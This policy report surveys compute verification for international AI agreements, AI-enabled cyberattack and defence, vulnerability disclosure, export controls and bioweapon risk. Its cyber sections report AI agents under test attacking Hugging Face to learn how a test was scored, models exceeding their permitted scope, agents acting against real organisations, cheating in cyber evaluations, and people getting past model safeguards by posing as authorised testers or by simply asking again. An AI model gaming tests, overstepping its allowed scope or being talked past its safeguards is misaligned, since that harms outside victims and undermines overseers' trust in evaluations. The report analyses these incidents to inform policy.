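Baker and colleagues combine most of these methods into six layers: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But the layers are not fully independent, because a state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

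Baker and colleagues consider the layers that rely on people the closest to ready. States will probably still be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve many open problems. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but they are more hopeful about an early agreement, because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for unfinished technology. They also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call this unclear. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about measuring power use and build a whole layer around sensors, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can reliably show what a chip is doing.

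Koopmanschap and Barten are the most confident about declared chips. They argue that inspectors can have the power cut off if monitoring leaves any doubt, and that new chips are easy to control because so few factories make them. They see hidden chips as the weak point. However, their confidence is purely technical, because they assume that states carry out the measures properly and leave open how the United States and China would check each other. A state that had agreed to inspections might still refuse to switch off its best data centre if a foreign inspector had doubts.

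The studies also differ on how small a site needs monitoring. Baker and colleagues cover uses of thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could split one large training run across several sites with around 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

Enforcing export controls demands less of these methods than verifying an international agreement. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce all the methods they examine within about a year, with private auditors doing much of the work because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few staff. They suggest that governments could also use export enforcement to test the methods before relying on them in an international agreement.

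### Secrets, old chips and remote shut-off

States have good reason to worry that inspections could expose their secrets. Chip logs and network traffic could reveal a company's training methods, and a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Hoefer fears that location checks would create a security weakness, and that honest companies would bear most of the burden while smugglers evaded them. Delay checks partly address these concerns because they can show that a chip is in an approved country without giving its address. But Fleet Intelligence reveals more, and methods that check what a chip computes need much more information.

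Millions of chips already in use lack features that future checks may need. Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, but its cryptographic proof that hardware is genuine works only on newer generations, according to TecnoAndroid. Owners could fit separate devices to old chips, or states could let inspectors monitor them. A state could cheat by not declaring some of its chips, so other states would need intelligence work to find any missing from a new register.

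Remote shut-off worries buyers more than tracking does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for hardware that can cap the size of a training run or shut down large groups of chips that exceed an agreed limit. This would make an agreement much easier to enforce, but it would also let whoever controls the shut-off threaten every company and ministry that relies on the chips. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world could accept that risk from the United States.

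The Chip Security Act would only require chips' locations to be tracked. When Nvidia launched its tracking software, the company denied that the software contained a "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). But Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before going online, and buyers abroad could reasonably see the tracking requirement as a first step towards this. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could switch off another country's chips.

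### When the same result needs fewer chips

Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If that requirement falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a model that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 6,000 in two years, few enough that satellites might well miss them. At his team's older estimate of 1.68-fold a year, the model would still need about 35,000 after two years and would take more than four years to fall below 10,000. How long verification stays useful therefore depends heavily on the rate of decline, which is very uncertain.

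Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly lower the limit. Each reduction would bring more sites under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of those sites would have nothing to do with frontier AI, but inspectors would first have to confirm that.

### What chip counts miss in cyberattacks and biology

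Counting chips works best for activities that need many of them. Someone planning a single cyberattack can use a company's model over the internet, or download an open-weight model and run it on one server. Even a perfect register of chips would show only that the server was in the right place and with its rightful owner. Checks on how the owner used it might reveal more, but they would have to cover millions of ordinary customers.

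Many protein-design models are much smaller than frontier models, and a university laboratory can train some of them on a handful of chips. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which would still miss the smallest of these models. Lowering the threshold would subject ordinary research to inspection without showing which work was dangerous.

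Chip verification could do more before a frontier model reaches the public than afterward. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any serious risk before deploying it widely. Inspectors could check that the developer had tested the same model it was about to deploy. If the developer later published the weights, chip checks could not show who had downloaded them or what those people were doing with them.

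## What does AI change in cyberattack and defence?

AI models can now find unknown flaws in real software and break into simulated company networks without human help. This speeds up both attackers and defenders, but an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a defender still has to get a fix onto every affected machine. In the short run this probably helps attackers more, at least against organisations that are slow to patch, but it is much less clear who gains in the long run.

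### The race to the patch

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a widely used program. If the program's maker ran the model, its engineers must write, test and publish a patch, which every user then has to install. An attacker who ran the model could build an exploit straight away, while nobody else knows the flaw exists.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what the developer fixed. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a patch, and attackers need 20 days to turn it into an exploit. The company is exposed for 10 days. If an AI model cuts the attackers' work to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. To get back to 10, it would have to install patches within 11 days.

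Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This is hard for organisations that must first check that a patch won't break a production line or a hospital scanner.

### What models do well, and what still takes people

To steal a company's data, an attacker has to choose a target, get into its network, find and exploit weaknesses, avoid detection, and use the data. AI models are best at the middle steps.

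*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives the most detailed breakdown. Irregular ran its tests with OpenAI and set the model 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It found zero-day vulnerabilities in a widely used database, a common browser and a mobile device. The database flaw would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. The browser flaw was less serious. The testers had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that contains malicious web pages, and in normal use an attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

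In shorter exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but its success rate at evading detection was 52%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges on real systems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Attackers also need access to a capable model that will answer their requests. *Path to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra, but OpenAI can restrict or close a suspicious account before the tenth.

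### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

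In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

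Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck could explain part of the rise from 3 to 6. A model that succeeds half the time would still finish three or fewer in about one of every six sets of ten. The average number of steps is firmer evidence, and by July it had reached 28.5 for the best American models.

"The Last Ones" was also an easy target. Its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find, no defenders were watching, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the April test only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

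AISI measures the speed of progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long an expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. That means the length grows almost sixfold in a year rather than almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set can no longer measure the limits of the best models.

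### A better-defended network

AISI therefore built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for the hardest one, a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted attack route. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

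GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network's defences and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it should have been. A mistake in setting up the router put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections for stored login details because they didn't work well in the simulation. Antivirus-style software was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

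Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* cites the NCSC's view that in other ways the test network may be more secure than many live company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He says the test is no evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

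AISI describes its results as a lower bound, because a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. That is fair for the network it tested, but nobody yet knows how much an alert defender would lower the results. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a raw score can overstate a model's skill unless testers check how the model achieved it.

### Attacks on real organisations

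In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions, though it sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Outsiders could check little of this because Anthropic published few technical details. If its account is right, attackers in one country used a model from another to target victims in several more, and only Anthropic could see the whole campaign.

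The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI agents under test, not from a hostile group. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. It took Hugging Face real effort to fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Both companies are American, so the attack is only indirect evidence of harm across borders. But agents that can reach one outside company over the internet can also reach a foreign one, as the Australian government found when agents reached its website.

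Government testers have had similar trouble. OpenAI reports that its models and another developer's exceeded the permitted scope in 19 cases during a British test that began on 25 July, with two of the cases involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organisations. A safety test in one country can therefore cause an incident that other governments need to know about.

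Deliberate attacks have also become more common. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen the increase since September. Attackers have adapted security-testing programs such as Artex, which direct AI agents to probe a target, and often combine them with cheap open models. Artex was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. In November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said it appeared to be AI-enabled, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not identified the tools or methods.

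These attacks are less sophisticated than laboratory results might suggest. The agents mostly look for default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC says the tools give attackers nothing they couldn't already get. So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

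### How soon do open models catch up?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

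The open models were also far cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before its maker was due to publish the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. This is close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate. But Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, it produced no exploit that could take full control, while the best American models produced 20 on average.

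How far open models lag behind closed ones therefore depends on which skill is measured. The lag could also grow, because the open models in AISI's July estimate had only caught up with closed models from before the jump in April. Even so, the NCSC expects open models to reach cyber skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027.

Defenders can prepare during the lag before a new AI ability reaches open models. Suppose the lag is 4 months and a hospital needs 6 months to replace a vulnerable system. If the hospital starts on the first day, it is exposed for 2 months. If it first spends 3 months getting the money approved, it is exposed for 5. With a 7-month lag, starting on the first day would let it finish a month early. These figures are optimistic because they assume the hospital is safe until the open model arrives. A state with its own frontier model could attack sooner, as could a criminal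 who got past a closed model's safeguards. Trusted access might help the hospital's suppliers find flaws earlier, but it would not speed up the replacement.

### Will attack or defence gain more in the long run?

AI may favour defence because software makers can run models on their own code before they release it, and each flaw they fix is gone for every user. Whether this is enough depends partly on how dense vulnerabilities are, a question the security expert Dan Geer raised in 2014. If they are sparse, defenders could eventually find most of them, but if they are dense, attackers will always find others.

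Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that better tools for finding flaws may help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders have equally good tools that find flaws independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have not fixed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use 9 on average. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, and falls back to 9 when each side finds 90%.

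| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |

If defenders fix everything they find, attackers gain as the tools improve until the tools find half of the flaws, then lose ground. If defenders fix only half of what they find, attackers keep gaining however good the tools become. In reality, two copies of the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever looks first. Defenders would look first if they got new models earlier and used them.

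There are early signs that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. A British government project that searches government code with frontier models found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar search of its own systems. The NCSC expects AI-run defence to become the best response to attacks by AI agents, but says it will take time to mature.

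The argument that AI favours attackers relies more on how organisations behave than on what models can find. Most successful attacks still use known vulnerabilities, weak passwords or deceived employees, and searching code for new flaws fixes none of these. Some old systems can't be patched. The NCSC also warns of a widening gap between organisations that defend themselves with AI and those with weak security. A large cloud company could become safer while a small hospital becomes easier to attack, and countries with few security engineers have many more organisations like the hospital.

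## What would joint cyber defence involve?

Joint cyber defence would mostly be routine work, such as checking reports of software flaws, writing patches and helping hospitals and water companies install them. Companies already do some of this across borders. Sharing the most capable models has been harder, because the company that owns a model, or that company's government, can withdraw access at any time.

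### The letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organisations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning that defenders had "a limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, lists Anthropic, Google, Cisco and two German companies, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, among the signatories. They make requests of four groups:

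- Every organisation should treat cyber defence like an emergency that only critical business operations can outrank. It should fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and protect systems that it can't patch in other ways.
- Security companies should test defences continuously against frontier models, share what they learn about attackers, and help operators of critical infrastructure install fixes.
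- Governments should coordinate their responses internationally, pay for the defence of essential services that lack money or staff, speed up trusted access, and "impose costs on attackers".
- AI developers should provide models, funding and training, and make it possible to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.

The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* notes that the letter does not specify any sums of money. The letter also sets no deadlines, and nobody would check whether the signatories had done their part. The signatories do not ask AI developers to hold back a model until defenders are ready. Many signatories sell the tools they recommend, so there is reason to be wary of their remedies, though the weaknesses they describe are real.

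A week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised defenders $1 billion, which the company hoped they would use within six months. Much of this is discounted access to OpenAI's models, so its value depends on OpenAI's prices. The programme began in the United States, and OpenAI said it intended to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

The American government, however, cut the staff of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by about a third in 2025, according to Crellin.

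### One flaw, from discovery to repair

wolfSSL is a free library of encryption code that billions of devices use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit that could forge certificates, the digital documents with which a website proves its identity. An attacker could have set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed that flaw, but thousands of others are still waiting.

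Someone first has to check whether a possible flaw is real. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. The number of reviewers limits how fast flaws can be checked, so governments could help by lending reviewers or paying for more.

The finder then tells the maintainers in private, because a public warning would also reach attackers. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with nearly two-thirds of the flaws reported without an outside check. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already getting large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers may also live in another country and not reply. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*,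 Anthropic will pass a report to an outside coordinator if the maintainers don't reply within 15 days. AI developers could share a coordinator, so that a maintainer gets one report of a flaw instead of several.

The longest delay comes at the next step, writing the patch. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November it knew of 629 patches, but the number of unpatched flaws had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers were patching about three flaws a day while Anthropic was reporting about 21. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some unchecked reports are wrong.

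Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair open-source software, because companies have paid staff. In three weeks, users of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws. Paying open-source maintainers is therefore probably one of the best uses of any joint fund. It would also help every country that uses the software, including China, without giving anyone access to a restricted model.

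Once a patch exists, national response teams warn the organisations that need it. If the flaw is in a library like wolfSSL, each device maker also has to build the fix into its own update. Operators then have to decide which updates to install first. CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 newly published flaws in 2026 by mid-November, or roughly 300 a day. Only 1,363 of them, about four a day, were known to be urgent because attackers had used them.

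CISA, the American cyber defence agency, publishes a widely used list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Tyler Reguly, a security researcher quoted in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), said in October that only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on the list that year, and advised companies to patch those first. Defenders abroad use the list too, so cuts at CISA could affect them. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that another American agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, set aside about 29,000 older entries in its flaw database in April without fully analysing them. Other governments could share this work by adding the attacks they see to a common list. But such a list always lags behind attackers, because evidence of an attack may take months to surface.

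Patching too fast is also risky. Experts and American officials told CNA that hurried patches had probably contributed to disruptions in banking and travel that autumn, though the causes remained unclear. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) advises companies to test every patch on less important systems first. Hospitals with the same scanner could share their test results instead of each repeating the work.

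The last step is publication. Anthropic's general deadline has been 90 days after it reports a flaw. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if they are critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for more time. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

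Shorter deadlines can make sense even when maintainers are overwhelmed, because secrecy protects users only until attackers find the flaw themselves. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding it each month, the risk over three months is about 6%. If capable models raise the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month risk is about 66%. But publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to attackers who might never have found it. A shorter deadline is worth that risk only if it gets the flaw fixed sooner, and an exhausted volunteer may not be able to work any faster.

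### Can governments be trusted with unpatched flaws?

Each government or company that learns about an unpatched flaw could leak it. Intelligence agencies also have a reason to keep some flaws secret so they can use them. The US National Security Agency had a Windows exploit called EternalBlue, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so slow patching was also partly to blame.

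Several governments now have ways to learn of flaws early. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, a requirement that was due to start in September 2026. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to taking part. The Chinese government's early access to flaws worried American investigators after Log4j, and the European and American arrangements could worry foreign governments for the same reason.

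Anthropic's public ledger offers a partial safeguard. For each flaw it finds, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. A government could use a similar ledger to show how long it had known about a flaw, but it could leave out any it wanted to keep secret. It is therefore safer to tell only the people who can fix a flaw, and to warn other countries as soon as a patch is ready.

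### Who gets the strongest models?

Trusted access means giving vetted defenders a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* names only American partners, including Microsoft, Apple, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of countries that includes Germany, France, Japan, India, South Korea and Australia. All of these are friendly to the United States. Anthropic did not name any of the new partners in its announcement, so it did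 not reveal which foreign banks or power companies would get the model.

Britain is the clearest case of a foreign government with early access to a model, because its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI has worked on cyber testing and standards with official bodies in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and elsewhere, according to ITPro. But a government allowed to test a model is not necessarily allowed to use it to defend its agencies' networks.

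For most Glasswing partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising organisations by the number of people an attack could affect makes sense when few can have access, but it favours the makers of widely used software. An attack on a water company in a country of ten million people could not affect that many, though the company may still benefit if its suppliers get access and find flaws in the products it uses.

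Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, and by June it had invited about 200 organisations. But every new partner is another possible leak. If each had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights, since the company can close the account. In September Anthropic still limited a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

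OpenAI's Daybreak programme is larger, with 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by early September. Its Blue level offers the company's main models for common defensive tasks, and its Red level offers specialised models for more sensitive work. OpenAI also lets security companies build the models into their own products. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports partnerships with 16 such vendors. A foreign hospital could use a vendor's service without applying to OpenAI, but OpenAI would then depend on the vendor to notice misuse.

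### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

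Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could affect any company that had built such a model into its internal tools, because foreign employees might use the model without knowing it.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without good reason. A White House official told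 Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

The US government first restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to important new models and prompt warnings about serious ways around their safeguards.

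The order showed that Washington could cut off even close allies without notice, and foreign politicians concluded that their countries depended too much on the United States. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The immediate loss was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The European Commission had proposed measures to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology before the order.

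Politics makes this harder for allies to accept. Earlier in 2026 the US Defense Department had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An ally that loses access to a model may not know whether the reason is a technical danger or a political dispute in Washington. An access agreement could promise trusted foreign defenders notice before they lose access, but the United States would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it treated the June case as an emergency.

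Allies could build their own frontier models, but this would take years and a great deal of money. Open-weight models are a quicker backup, and no government can switch them off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American controls on closed models could push allied defenders towards using them.

### Warnings, attribution and penalties

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence in an alliance called the Five Eyes. Ten days after the order against Anthropic, the leaders of their cyber agencies published a joint warning, the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). They expected AI to transform cyberattack and defence within months and urged companies to patch faster, replace unsupported systems and rehearse for break-ins, advice they acknowledged was not new. The statement does not promise money, staff or access to models,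 even among the five countries.

Financial regulators can go further because they have legal power over banks. A group of cyber experts from the G7's finance ministries, central banks and regulators published a statement on AI in September 2025, but it set no regulatory expectations. The EU has binding rules for financial firms, which since January 2025 have required banks and insurers to report major computer incidents, normally within 24 hours of discovering them. These reports can help supervisors spot an attack spreading from one country's banks to another's.

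Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as the internet addresses they use, the digital fingerprints of their programs and how they move through a network. AI agents can change addresses and rewrite programs quickly, so descriptions of attackers' methods probably stay useful for longer. AI developers also have evidence that governments lack, such as Anthropic's records of the spying campaign it disclosed in November 2025, but a developer has no such records if attackers run its open-weight model on their own machines. The secure channels that Altman proposed at the Security Council would help only if developers used them to warn foreign victims promptly.

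In joint attribution, several governments publicly name the state or group they think carried out an attack. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries accused three Chinese companies of supporting a spying campaign against telecommunications networks. They also published technical details that operators could use to look for intruders, which helped defenders even if the accusation did not deter the attackers.

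Penalties are harder to coordinate. The EU can freeze foreign hackers' assets and ban them from entering, but only if all 27 member governments agree. Even then, a hacker who works for a foreign state and never travels to Europe may lose little.

### What the cybercrime conventions cover

Two international agreements help police pursue attackers in other countries.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
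|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | October 2025 |
| Participation | About 80 countries, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe | More than 70 countries signed when it opened, including China and Russia |
| Notable absences | China, Russia and India | The United States did not sign when it opened |
| Help with electronic evidence | For any crime | For the offences it lists and for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

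Both conventions require members to outlaw breaking into computers and to have a contact who can answer urgent requests at any hour. Speed matters because, within days or weeks, an internet company may delete the records that identify an attacker. The UN convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It could eventually give American allies a formal way to send requests to China and Russia, but a government can refuse a request that it thinks would harm its security. Neither convention is likely to help against hackers who work for their own government.

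Human rights groups and technology companies have criticised the UN convention because a government could use it to seek evidence against critics or journalists whose work it treats as a serious crime. Security researchers are also at risk, because neither convention requires countries to limit the offence of illegal access to people with dishonest intentions, though both allow it. Someone who finds and reports a flaw in a foreign system could therefore be prosecuted, which may discourage work that joint defence needs.

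The offences in both conventions also cover only intentional acts. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July, so a similar accident would be hard to prosecute across borders under either one.

### Countries that cannot act on a warning

A warning does little to protect someone whose device no longer gets updates. In September 2026, about 41% of web traffic from Windows computers in India came from Windows 10, according to NDTV. Microsoft now sends security fixes for that system only to users who sign up for an extended programme. About one in five Android devices browsing the web in India ran a version that no longer gets critical system fixes from Google. Earlier surveys also found that unlicensed software was common on Indian computers.

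Poorer countries would gain more from money, replacement equipment and technicians than from more security bulletins. The August letter asks governments to fund essential services that can't afford to protect themselves, but it doesn't say whether rich countries should pay for poorer ones. Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for extended security updates in a country like India, because attackers could otherwise use its old devices against targets elsewhere.

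## How much does AI add to the risk of biological weapons?

AI models clearly help beginners answer difficult questions about biology. It is much less clear that they help them with laboratory work, because the best experiment so far was too small to settle the question and used models from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their newest models as able to help someone with little training make a known biological weapon, but they describe this as a precaution.

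### Two routes and four stages

A general model such as Claude or ChatGPT could help a beginner copy a known disease agent by explaining scientific papers and helping to work out why an experiment failed. A specialised biological model could help an expert design something new. Developers train these models on genetic or protein sequences, and researchers use them to predict how changing a molecule would alter what it does. General models could increase the number of people able to cause harm, while specialised ones could make the worst attacks more severe.

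The two routes are starting to merge, because general models can now operate specialised ones. An industry body's brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), warns that the combination may have abilities that testers miss when they examine each part alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence. OpenAI gave Astra laboratory data and a specialised model's output, then asked it to rank altered versions of a protein by how well they would work. Astra scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while a simple method based on a specialised model scored 0.288. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so the newer model was no better on this test.

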